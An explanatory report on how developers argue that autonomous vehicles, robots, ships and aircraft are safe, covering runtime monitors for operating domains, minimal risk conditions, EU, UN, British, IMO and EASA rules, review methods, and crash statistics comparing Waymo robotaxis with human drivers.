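Osborne and Hawkins do not assign a response to every combination. A developer might choose these:

| Light level | Lights ahead | Infrared camera | Response |
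|---|---|---|---|
| Above 11 lux | Working | Working | Normal speed |
| 11 lux or less | Failed | Working | Lower speed |
| Above 11 lux | Failed | Failed | Lower speed, because daylight may fade |
| 11 lux or less | Failed | Failed | Stop where the robot causes least obstruction |

A robot that can no longer see properly would have difficulty reaching that place, so it should ideally choose the place before the third condition occurs.

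After the robot orders a lower speed, it must check that it has actually slowed down. Osborne and Hawkins call this secondary monitoring. When conditions improve, the robot must remove the restriction. This requires hysteresis, because clouds moving quickly across the sun may make the light cross 11 lux repeatedly, and the robot would otherwise slow down and speed up each time.

Suppose the lights and the camera have failed, and successive readings are 12, 10, 12, 10, 13 and 16 lux. With a single threshold at 11 lux, the robot changes its response four times. If it restricts its operation at 11 lux but waits for 15 lux before lifting the restriction, it changes only twice. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest treating the system as outside its ODM for a minimum period. Either method keeps the robot's operation restricted for longer than necessary, which is usually acceptable in an office but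 could be hazardous for a car still driving slowly on a motorway after the rain has stopped.

Osborne and Hawkins advise monitoring the condition that directly affects safety. In rain, for example, the car would check whether a sensor is covered and how much friction the road offers. Technology for this already exists, whereas nobody can reliably forecast rain at an exact spot. But a car may be able to measure the loss of friction only once it is on the slippery road. A rain sensor might give an earlier warning, so a developer could reasonably monitor both the rain and its effects.

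### How well do runtime monitors work?

It is harder to recognise a boundary when a learned model has to interpret camera images, because a simple light or wind sensor may not reveal that the model is about to fail. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three types of monitor on a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing:

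- The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the permitted range for an approach.
- The out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are unusual compared with the training images.
- The model-scope monitor checks whether values inside the model resemble those that accompanied correct detections during training.

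They trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway, detected one that was not there or placed it too inaccurately. The results, converted here to a rate per 1,000 images, were:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
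| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Out-of-distribution | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Model-scope | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together the monitors caught almost half the errors, but they rejected 408 of every 1,000 images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 82 errors, or 41 per cent of the total. The model was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images that the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2 per cent without any monitor.

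In the ODD monitor's test, the model was wrong on about 22 per cent of the images outside the permitted range and 20 per cent of those inside it, so leaving the ODD barely predicted whether the model would fail. The monitor's alarms correctly indicated that the aircraft had left the range the developers had specified, but they were counted as false when the model found the runway anyway.

The test provides little evidence about whether the monitor would miss departures from the ODD. The monitor used the exact position and angle recorded with each image, so its inputs had no measurement error. The ODD also required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check the weather because the dataset contained no weather information.

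Dario and colleagues then corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness, each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors. The out-of-distribution monitor was usually the better of the two at catching errors, but its performance varied greatly (all figures are percentages of all images):

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
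|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, lightest level | 31.9 | 0 | 67.9 |
| Fog, heaviest level | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 |
| Frosted blur, medium level | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 |

With light noise, the monitor missed no errors because it rejected nearly every image, including the two-thirds that the model had handled correctly. With medium frosted blur, it missed about 85 per cent of the errors. The monitor checks only four general properties of an image, and frosted blur apparently did not change them enough to trigger a rejection.

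Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors they tested reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. However, they chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, so better ones may well exist. The monitors also checked each image separately, whereas a landing aircraft takes many images and could compare them.

#### Estimating confidence

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor for automated valet parking that produces a confidence score instead of accepting or rejecting an image. The monitor uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another, to combine the current weather, road type and speed with estimates of how complete the training data are and how uncertain the model is. The network recalculates the score when it starts to rain.

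The researchers tested the monitor in a driving simulator while a script changed the weather. The test showed that the calculation could run during a drive, but the researchers give no rates for missed departures or false alarms. The score also depends on probabilities that experts first estimate and may later refine with data, so a precise score could reflect a poor estimate.

The boundaries the method learned from simulated driving also need checking, because two of the published rules contradict each other. Under the same conditions of light, visibility and sun angle, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while the other puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if rainfall is no more than 1.84 cm an hour. A car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain would therefore be both inside and outside the ODD.

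#### Rare conditions and false alarms

False alarms can outnumber real ones even if a monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose a truck encounters heavy snow in one of every 1,000 checks, and its monitor misses 1 per cent of those cases and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other checks. In 100,000 checks there would be 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If the truck stopped at each alarm, more than 90 per cent of its stops would be unnecessary. Requiring several alarms in a row before stopping would reduce the number of unnecessary stops but delay the response to real snow.

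Loba and colleagues suggest tracking the share of snowfall that the monitor misses once trucks are in service. To calculate this share, the operator would need a source besides the trucks' own records, such as a weather station or a person who reviews the video, because a truck does not record snow that its monitor misses. Tracking false alarms would also be wise, because every unnecessary stop carries risks.

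### Choosing a minimal risk condition

A vehicle may have to stop in a minimal risk condition after it breaks down or leaves its ODD, or after the driver fails to respond to a takeover request. According to BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), the form of that condition depends heavily on the ODD. A shuttle on a quiet service road may be able to stop where it is, but that would be a bad choice on a motorway.

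Carmakers have had trouble turning the idea of a minimal risk condition into a choice of where to stop. Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) sought to base the choice on conditions in the environment and the vehicle. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) considers the term ambiguous and has published a proposal for a hierarchy of conditions that depends on the circumstances. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, also call for hierarchies, because a vehicle can lose different abilities during a trip. For a truck on a motorway, a hierarchy might look like this:

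| Preference | Where the truck stops | What it must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a rest area | Drive to the exit, follow the slip road and park |
| 2 | On the hard shoulder | Change lanes and check that the shoulder is clear |
| 3 | In its lane | Stay in its lane and brake |

Reaching the best place to stop requires the most ability, and the truck may have lost some of it. If its side sensors have failed, it may be unable to move to the hard shoulder safely. This is another reason to recognise the boundary early, while the truck can still reach a better place to stop.

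The truck in Warg's example stops in its current lane if the driver does not take back control. In heavy snow, the driver of a car approaching from behind at 80 km/h might see only 50 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking limited to 3 m/s², the car needs about 116 metres to stop, so it will hit the truck unless it can steer around it. If the truck had continued at 40 km/h, a gap of about 37 metres would have been enough for the car to slow to the same speed without hitting it.

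However, the truck should not necessarily keep moving, because if it cannot detect obstacles in the snow, it may hit something at 40 km/h. The developers would need a separate argument that it can drive at this speed in these conditions, such as an argument for a reduced operating domain. Without one, they have to compare the risk of driving on for a few minutes with the risk of standing in traffic until help arrives. According to Ferreira and Fallahi, a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues showed that both the timing of the manoeuvre and the way a vehicle stops affect safety after a fault.

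SACE's "minimum risk strategy" is broader than a minimal risk condition because it does not have to end in a stop. An underwater vehicle that sinks too deep should rise to a permitted depth. A satellite that loses contact with the ground may need to turn its solar panels towards the sun, point its antenna at the earth and wait for commands. A car in a snowstorm has no control over the weather, so it needs some other way to reduce the risk. The strategy can also include handing control to a person, if that person can respond in time.

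Gyllenhammar and colleagues treat a minimal risk condition as a way to remain inside the ODD, while SACE uses its strategy for operation outside it. A developer has to plan for both the truck that parks before snow arrives, as in the first case, and the one caught in snow, as in the second. A rest area that is a good choice before the storm may be out of reach once it starts.

The developers' choice also affects who bears the risk. Stopping in the lane may protect people ahead of a truck that can no longer detect them, but it endangers the drivers behind. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the engineers who decide whether a risk is acceptable are often not the people exposed to it. They therefore ask developers to document and communicate their reasons for that decision.

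## What do standards and laws require of the argument?

If a truck's developers decide that it should stop in its lane in heavy snow, they may have to defend that decision to someone else. In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly investigates after they go on sale. Developers anywhere can also follow a voluntary standard and ask an independent assessor to examine their safety case.

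Rules also differ in what developers must defend. Some list tests that the vehicle must pass. Most of the newer ones set goals, such as not causing collisions, and leave developers to argue that the vehicle meets them.

### Voluntary standards

UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL published in 2020. It sets out what a safety case should consider but does not prescribe a design or a pass mark. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, explain that it includes prompts for engineers of the form "Have you considered this?" Developers choose the operational design domain (ODD), so they could apply the standard to a car that operates only in one car park.

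Wagner and Carlan's framework gives developers a ready-made top for the argument. Its main claim is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate in its ODD. Three claims support it:

- The organisations that build and run the vehicle manage safety well and have a sound safety culture.
- Engineers designed and tested the vehicle rigorously, with the identified hazards in mind.
- The organisations deal properly with hazards that come to light in operation.

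The framework includes the claim about operation because developers cannot have enough crash data before deployment to show that a vehicle is safer than a human driver. Wagner and Carlan want developers to combine the evidence they have with a commitment to keep checking. They warn against using this as an excuse to release a poor product and fix it with updates.

The framework attaches safety performance indicators to the claims, as Loba and colleagues do, so that the claims can be checked. "Lagging" indicators, such as crashes and near hits, measure harm or something close to it. "Leading" indicators, such as a sensor's malfunction rate, may give an earlier warning. If an indicator shows that a claim is false, the operator may have to ground the whole fleet while engineers find the cause.

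The framework is less clear about human oversight. Wagner and Carlan define an automated driver as one that operates without human intervention, but they include every level of automation down to Level 0, where a person drives. Developers whose argument relies on a human supervisor would have to add claims about that person's attention and response time.

ISO addresses similar topics in ISO/TS 5083:2025, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes as a comprehensive framework for the safety of automated driving systems. It includes monitoring vehicles in the field and treats cybersecurity monitoring separately. Within this process, developers could use ISO 34503 to describe the scope and ISO 21448 to look for hazardous scenarios. Neither ISO/TS 5083 nor UL 4600 is binding unless a law or contract refers to it.

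### European approval, and a test in a car park

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's binding rules for vehicles that drive themselves without a driver's help. The manufacturer declares the ODD, and an approval authority or its technical service assesses the vehicle. Because these systems are too complex to assess by tests alone, the regulation also requires documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its life, and it requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system. EU requirements to monitor whether a driver is available do not apply, since the safety of a fully automated vehicle should not depend on a driver.

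Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to use this route only for specific uses and, under the EU's small-series scheme, for no more than 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. The amendment adds technical requirements for this use, and they show how a law can combine goals with prescribed tests:

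| Fixed by the regulation | Chosen by the manufacturer | Decided by the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed of 30 km/h | A maximum speed to suit the car park | |
| Avoid all collisions with anything in the car's path in the direction of driving | The safety distance | The criteria for passing |
| A list of basic test scenarios | Which of them are relevant to the ODD | Whether to add more |

The collision requirement expressly departs from the general rules for automated vehicles and is stricter than they are. No moving car could guarantee meeting it if it were read literally. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 2.4 metres to stop even from 10 km/h, and a person can step out closer than that. The authority therefore has considerable influence through the scenarios and criteria it chooses.

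In one test, testers place an object in the car's path behind a curve, just past the top of a ramp and in several other awkward places. The car must stop, then continue when they remove the object. If a pillar hid the object until the same car was 5 metres away, the car could stop in time only if it were travelling at just under 17 km/h or slower, so the manufacturer would have to choose a maximum speed well below 30 km/h for that car park.

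The size of the test object is a weak point because the manufacturer specifies it and the regulation's definition sets no minimum. The regulation defines the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. If the system cannot detect a crawling toddler, the manufacturer could specify something larger, and the car could then pass every test with that object. The authority would have to notice the problem and refuse to accept the choice.

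Some of the requirements cover decisions that safety engineers would otherwise have to make themselves. The car may continue its trip without going to a minimal risk condition if a positioning error makes it appear to leave its ODD and the system confirms that it is still inside. If the ODD excludes passengers, the system may operate only when no person or animal is in the car. An operating manual must assign the roles needed for safe operation and set out a process for assessing planned changes to the site, such as closing a ramp. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for compliance, even if the car relies on sensors that someone else installed in the car park.

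An analysis published by Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish Transport Agency, found that operating a car requires national rules on traffic, liability and use as well as an EU approval, because authorities and companies were uncertain about who would be responsible.

### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted what UN News (2026) called the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The rules consist of two instruments with similar content but different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 can also suit countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

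Neither rule bound manufacturers as soon as the forum voted. UN News expected entry into force within about a month, but the United Nations (2026) did not formally notify member countries of Regulation 185 until 30 July. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The GTR does not bind manufacturers directly. According to the US road safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026), each country is expected to start a process to bring some or all of the GTR into national law, and a country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

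According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft GTR requires the manufacturer to describe the ODD's geographical limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic. It states the required capabilities in general terms, sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology. The system must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to driving, and its behaviour "shall not cause a collision". If it cannot avoid a collision, it must try to make it less severe.

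The manufacturer has to derive specific safety objectives from a goal this general. Two manufacturers could assume different limits on how hard the car in front will brake, and so choose different following distances. The authority could approve both cars if it accepted both arguments, although the cars would not be equally safe behind one that braked very hard.

Japan's co-chair of the working group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests and pass-or-fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules therefore suit very different vehicles and technologies, but they leave more to the judgement of whoever assesses the safety case.

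#### How much is reasonable?

The rules compare the automated system with a "competent and careful human driver", much as British law does. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records draft guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the comparison, with no single approach preferred. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the comparison was a good general concept but insufficient without objective criteria. Without such criteria, two manufacturers could judge their cars against quite different ideas of a competent and careful driver.

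Testing involves a similar judgement. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by the software company Foretellix, quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation 185. A safety case must explain how the manufacturer selected scenarios to give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and which metrics and targets it used. Assessors then consider simulation, track tests and road tests together. Suppose the ODD of an airport shuttle allows up to 10 mm of rain an hour, but all its road tests took place in less than 2 mm. The manufacturer could fill the gap with simulations if it showed that the simulated rain was realistic enough.

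Total mileage alone is weak evidence, because it does not show which conditions the car encountered. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence, since road testing is one of the three kinds of testing that the assessors consider. The regulation lets the manufacturer propose its own coverage target, so an assessor needs enough expertise to recognise one that is too low.

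#### Who reads the safety case?

Under Regulation 185, an approval authority assesses the argument before the vehicle goes on sale. Because the participating countries recognise each other's approvals, one authority's mistake could affect roads in many countries. Several European regulators have already objected to the Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised driving system, although that approval was granted under different rules.

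The United States has no equivalent authority. Consumer Reports fears that safety cases there could become "unreviewed self-attestations", and wants NHTSA or independent experts to examine them. Federal law is also an obstacle because, as Sidley points out, it requires US vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to argue that a risk is not "unreasonable" is neither. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, although the text may influence them. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, including a proposed chapter on safety cases, and has invited comments until July 2027.

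#### The person who may have to take over

The UN rules also cover vehicles that rely on a "fallback user", who must take over when the system requests it. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the campaign group ETSC proposed several changes to this part of both instruments. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises the working papers, which show how much the adopted text left unclear.

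The proposal would make clear that an advance warning does not start a handover. Suppose a car allows 10 seconds for a handover and warns the driver to get ready 30 seconds before it starts. If the warning counted as the start, the 10 seconds would run out before the car had asked the driver to take control.

Under other proposals, a user would count as "suitably engaged" only if they were physically positioned to operate the controls and had responded appropriately to the transfer of control, which is better evidence than gaze direction alone. The car would hand over control gradually and could take it back if the user was not driving safely. It would also switch off any films or games available only during self-driving. If the user was still not engaged when the time ran out, the car would go to a minimal risk condition.

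Britain raised remote support at the same meeting. It distinguished between remotely shutting a system down, managing a fleet, assisting the automation and driving the vehicle, and suggested considering new requirements for what a vehicle must do when the support it expects does not arrive. Brettin and colleagues would answer that the vehicle must always be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

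A British paper found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. A manufacturer could therefore have a duty that assessors have no clear instructions to check. Japan has asked for work on end-to-end driving models because it is hard to see how they reach decisions, which also makes it hard to find the cause of an accident. The regulators submitted a guidance document in November 2026 that should help authorities apply the rules consistently, but it cannot by itself change what the regulation requires.

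China's representative told the UN forum that the country's regulation builds on the draft GTR with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, covers cars, buses and trucks at levels 3 and 4. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the driver of a level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the vehicle must be able to change lanes as part of its stopping manoeuvre, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A manufacturer therefore can't meet the standard by arguing that stopping in the lane is safe enough, as it might elsewhere.

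### Britain excludes the watchful driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A manufacturer therefore cannot get a self-driving feature authorised by promising that an attentive driver will correct its mistakes. Tesla's supervised system requires such a driver, so it would have to come under the rules for driver assistance.

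The Act allows a feature to have a "user-in-charge", who may have to take over after a request. The government decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and the authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which it may do so. The manufacturer proposes this scope, but the authorised version has legal force.

Ministers must consider the Act's Statement of Safety Principles when they judge safety. The statement is a standard for assessing performance, not a list of tests, and the government was still consulting on it in 2026. Manufacturers know they will have to convince ministers, but until the statement is final they won't know exactly how the standard will apply to their vehicles.

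### A ship without a crew still has a master

Under the MASS Code, IMO's code for autonomous ships, a ship counts as autonomous if its technology is designed and verified to control actions without human intervention (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The master still has overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board.

The law of the sea helps explain the combination. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers, and legal scholars have debated whether people on shore can fill these roles. The Code allows a master to be ashore, but this does not settle what the master must be able to do.

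"Responsibility" could mean that the master answers for the ship's conduct. A master can do that even for a ship that navigates entirely by itself, but it does not make the ship safer at the moment of danger. If the automation turns the wrong way three minutes before a collision, and the master on shore needs five minutes to understand the situation and act, the master might be legally responsible for the collision but could not have prevented it. The safety argument therefore could not rely on the master as a safeguard.

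Alternatively, responsibility could require the practical ability to intervene. The master would then need a reliable connection and enough time to respond, as in Rødseth and colleagues' comparison of response times with deadlines. This would make human oversight useful, but it would rule out functions that must act faster than anyone can respond, unless the ship had another safeguard for them. In either case, developers would be wise to name a responsible master and to count on the master's intervention only where they have measured the response time.

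The Code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026. It is goal-based and calls for the same level of safety, security and environmental protection as on a conventional ship. It strongly emphasises risk assessment and the centres from which people operate ships remotely. It does not bind IMO's member states, but ships that use it must still comply with the mandatory safety convention, SOLAS.

IMO plans to learn from this voluntary period before making the Code mandatory. Its safety committee was due to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan an "experience-building phase". IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. Shipowners who build to the present Code therefore cannot be sure that the mandatory code will allow the same division of roles between the master and the autonomous systems.

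### Aviation starts from the human role

EASA classifies AI by its relationship with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and level 3 covers more advanced automation. The specifications that EASA proposed in November 2025 deal with levels 1 and 2. They focus mainly on trustworthy machine learning and would require developers to define the conditions in which a learned component operates and how it shares tasks with its user.

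For an AI system that advises pilots, human oversight is therefore part of the design that EASA would assess. These proposals leave out level 3, so developers of an aircraft that needs no pilot cannot yet rely on them. EASA's rules for drones give the applicant less discretion, because SORA's tables set how strong the safety measures must be.

### Does approval end the experiment?

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Magnus Eriksson (2026) of Lund University examines Regulation 2022/1426 and doubts that European approval can do what people usually expect of it. Eriksson starts from the problem that nobody can fully verify an automated vehicle's real-world behaviour in a laboratory. Even if engineers could inspect all its software, some of that behaviour would emerge only when the vehicle encountered other people on the road.

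Eriksson identifies three ways the regulation responds to uncertainty. ODDs restrict where the vehicle drives itself. Scenario tests examine how the whole system behaves instead of how each component works. Road testing and surveillance after sale blur the boundary between testing a vehicle and putting it into use. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that members of the public become test subjects in an experiment that keeps expanding.

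The size of permitted fleets supports the first part of this conclusion. Suppose that human drivers kill somebody once every 200 million km, and that 1,500 automated vehicles each drive 50,000 km a year, or 75 million km in total. A year without a death would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only death rates higher than about one per 25 million km. To show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, the vehicles would need to drive about 600 million km without a death, which would take eight years. A larger fleet would cover that distance sooner but expose more people to the risk in the meantime.

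Supporters of in-service monitoring instead conclude that, since tests cannot reveal everything, somebody should check what happens after approval. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that monitoring can continue to validate a vehicle's safety throughout its life, including after software updates. It should also give an early indication if the vehicle behaves differently from what the authority expected at approval. Without monitoring, the public would face the same unknown risks, with less chance of anyone discovering them.

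The European Commission has tested possible indicators on SHRP2, an American collection of ordinary driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It scored how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time left before a collision scored 0.832. Both measures naturally shrink as a car approaches a collision, so the scores do not show how early a regulator would learn that a fleet was becoming dangerous. The data also came from human drivers.

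Monitoring also depends on what manufacturers report. Consumer Reports wants them to report whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, whether it had asked a person to intervene or started a minimal risk manoeuvre, and whether anybody was assisting remotely. It also wants them to report the distance driven autonomously, because ten crashes in a million kilometres is a much higher rate than ten in a billion. In its January 2026 survey, 89 per cent of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

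Eriksson's objection about the public has force even if monitoring works well. Unlike passengers, who can decline to ride in an automated taxi, cyclists cannot choose whether to share the road with one. The regulators' case is strongest when they limit the number of people at risk, set conditions for stopping a fleet and publish enough data for others to check their decisions. Starting unrestricted approval with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h fits that approach better than starting on motorways. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the International Automobile Federation (FIA) welcomed the UN rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

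### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Scope | Capabilities | Human oversight | Who judges | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Developer declares it | Developer argues that they are sufficient | Depends on the design | Independent assessor | No |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Developer declares it | Developer provides evidence from design, testing and the field | Depends on the design | Whoever the law or contract names | No |
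| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer declares it, for permitted uses | Goals and prescribed scenarios | No supervising driver | Approval authority | Yes |
| UN Regulation 185 | Manufacturer declares it | General goals and a safety case | Fallback user in some designs | Approval authority | Not yet |
| UN GTR 26 | Manufacturer declares it | General goals and a safety case | Fallback user in some designs | Depends on national law | Only through national law |
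| British Act and safety principles | Authorisation specifies it | Safety of careful and competent drivers | No constant monitoring; possible takeover | Government | Act yes; principles not final |
| IMO code | Operational envelope | As safe as a conventional ship | Master always responsible | Ship's flag state | No |
| EASA's AI proposals | Developer defines it | Evidence for learned components | Part of the design at levels 1 and 2 | Aviation authority | No |

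## How is the argument checked, and how have such arguments failed?

A law can name the authority that judges a safety case, but the authority still needs ways to find mistakes in the case. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) calls doubts about an argument's reasoning or evidence "assurance uncertainty". These include doubts about whether the argument will stay valid as the system, its surroundings and the public's expectations change. Different checks address different doubts, and most take place before the system enters service.

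### Checks before service

Developers start with validation, checking whether they have described the right surroundings and set the right objectives. Hawkins and colleagues want experienced people with a range of backgrounds to review the operating scenarios, and suggest showing them simulations to help them understand the scenarios. A cleaner in the office robot's building, for example, might point out that the corridors are wet every evening. Developers can also compare their scenarios with records from systems already in use. To check the safety objectives, reviewers can ask whether a robot that met all of them could still hurt somebody. Validation can reveal a missing scenario or objective only if a reviewer thinks of it or a record contains it.

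York's SACE guidance uses a black square, called an assurance claim point, to mark each place where it requires a separate argument about confidence. For the operating context, developers must show that they identified every feature of the surroundings that could affect safety, described each one in enough detail and found all the relevant scenarios. An entry for "doors" that omits glass doors would not be detailed enough.

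These confidence arguments can expose weakly supported claims. If a list of hazards is based only on one afternoon's meeting, the developers have to write that down. But much of the evidence SACE calls for here is the developers' own validation report. If they overlooked the glass door during validation, it will probably be missing from the confidence argument too.

In verification, developers check whether the system meets its objectives. In the revised verification stage of SACE version 1.1, they choose a strategy, write a plan that justifies the individual tests, and keep a log of what they did, what went wrong and how they fixed it. The tests should cover each safety requirement, the features of the surroundings in various combinations, the operating scenarios and rare but dangerous "edge cases". Besides passing the tests, the developers must argue that they ran enough of them, that they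 ran them carefully and that the robot they tested was sufficiently like the one they will deploy.

Engineers can use simulation for events that are too rare or dangerous to stage, if they can show that the simulation is realistic enough. Formal verification covers every state of a mathematical model of the system, but the model may omit something that matters on the road, so Hawkins and colleagues advise combining it with testing. Both methods can detect when a robot breaks an objective, but they will not show that an objective is missing.

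Developers who share an assumption may never think to test it. Burton and McDermid call complete ignorance of something relevant "ontological uncertainty", and argue that resolving it takes measures from outside the system and its assurance process. Independent reviewers can help because they may not share the assumption. However, a reviewer who reads a finished argument from top to bottom may follow its reasoning without questioning it.

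A more demanding approach is to ask reviewers to defeat the argument. For each important claim, they write down a way it could be false. The developers must then answer with evidence, change the design or record the doubt. Suppose the office robot's safety case relies on a receptionist to free any robot that gets stuck. A reviewer could object that a fire alarm might strand ten robots at once, just as the receptionist is leaving the building. This can reveal a false premise shared by every test, though it depends on the reviewers' imagination.

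SACE covers only the work before deployment, so developers need a separate process for monitoring the system in service, which some laws now require. Monitoring can detect changes in the system's surroundings and unanticipated mistakes. But because it relies on real events, somebody may get hurt before the developers learn that the argument was wrong.

### How much can mileage show?

Crash-free driving is the most obvious evidence from service, but for rare events it accumulates slowly. If a fleet causes λ deaths per mile, and the deaths occur independently, the probability that it will drive n miles without one is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

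e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death. The target rate is close to that of human drivers in the United States, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles.

A fleet whose true fatality rate was half the target would still probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 300 million miles without a death. After one death, it would need about 474 million miles in total to support the same claim.

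Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Over that distance, even a record of no deaths would rule out only death rates above 1.5 per 100 million miles.

The *n* in the formula should count only miles that the same system drove in similar conditions. If a software update changes how the car plans its path, the count for the new version starts at zero. After 10 million miles without a death, the bound for that version would still be 30 deaths per 100 million miles. The developers can argue that the old miles deserve some credit because most of the software is unchanged. If each old mile counted as a tenth of a new one, 200 million old miles would count as 20 million. But the formula can't be used to work out the right share,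 so the developers need engineering evidence about what the update affects.

A new scope causes a similar problem. According to figures Waymo published in 2025, human drivers have 0.10 crashes with serious injuries per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. Miles driven in Phoenix are therefore weak evidence about the safety of a service in San Francisco.

Simulation may allow engineers to test a new version sooner. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes simulated traffic in which human drivers make errors. The method adjusts how often drivers make each kind of error until the mix of simulated crashes matches real statistics. If the simulation produced too few rear-end crashes, for example, the method could make drivers inattentive more often. It assumes that doubling an error's frequency doubles the crashes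 it causes, which may not hold when several errors combine. Engineers can run each new software version through the same traffic, but this does not test how the software handles events that the simulation cannot produce.

### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Less serious crashes already happen often enough for researchers to compare rates. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and eleven groups of crash types. Waymo, which did the analysis, says its cars were in 79 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

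The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has since made its own comparison. In a study submitted to a journal in July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took Waymo's crashes from the reports that federal rules require and human drivers' crashes from state police databases. They compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places and period. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives these results:

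| Place | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |
| All four | 68% lower |

The overall figure depends on how Waymo divided its driving between the cities. If it had driven mostly in San Francisco, the same cars would have shown a much smaller advantage. The driverless total also includes only 64 crashes, which is enough to establish a large difference overall but too few to support strong conclusions about rare, severe crashes in one city.

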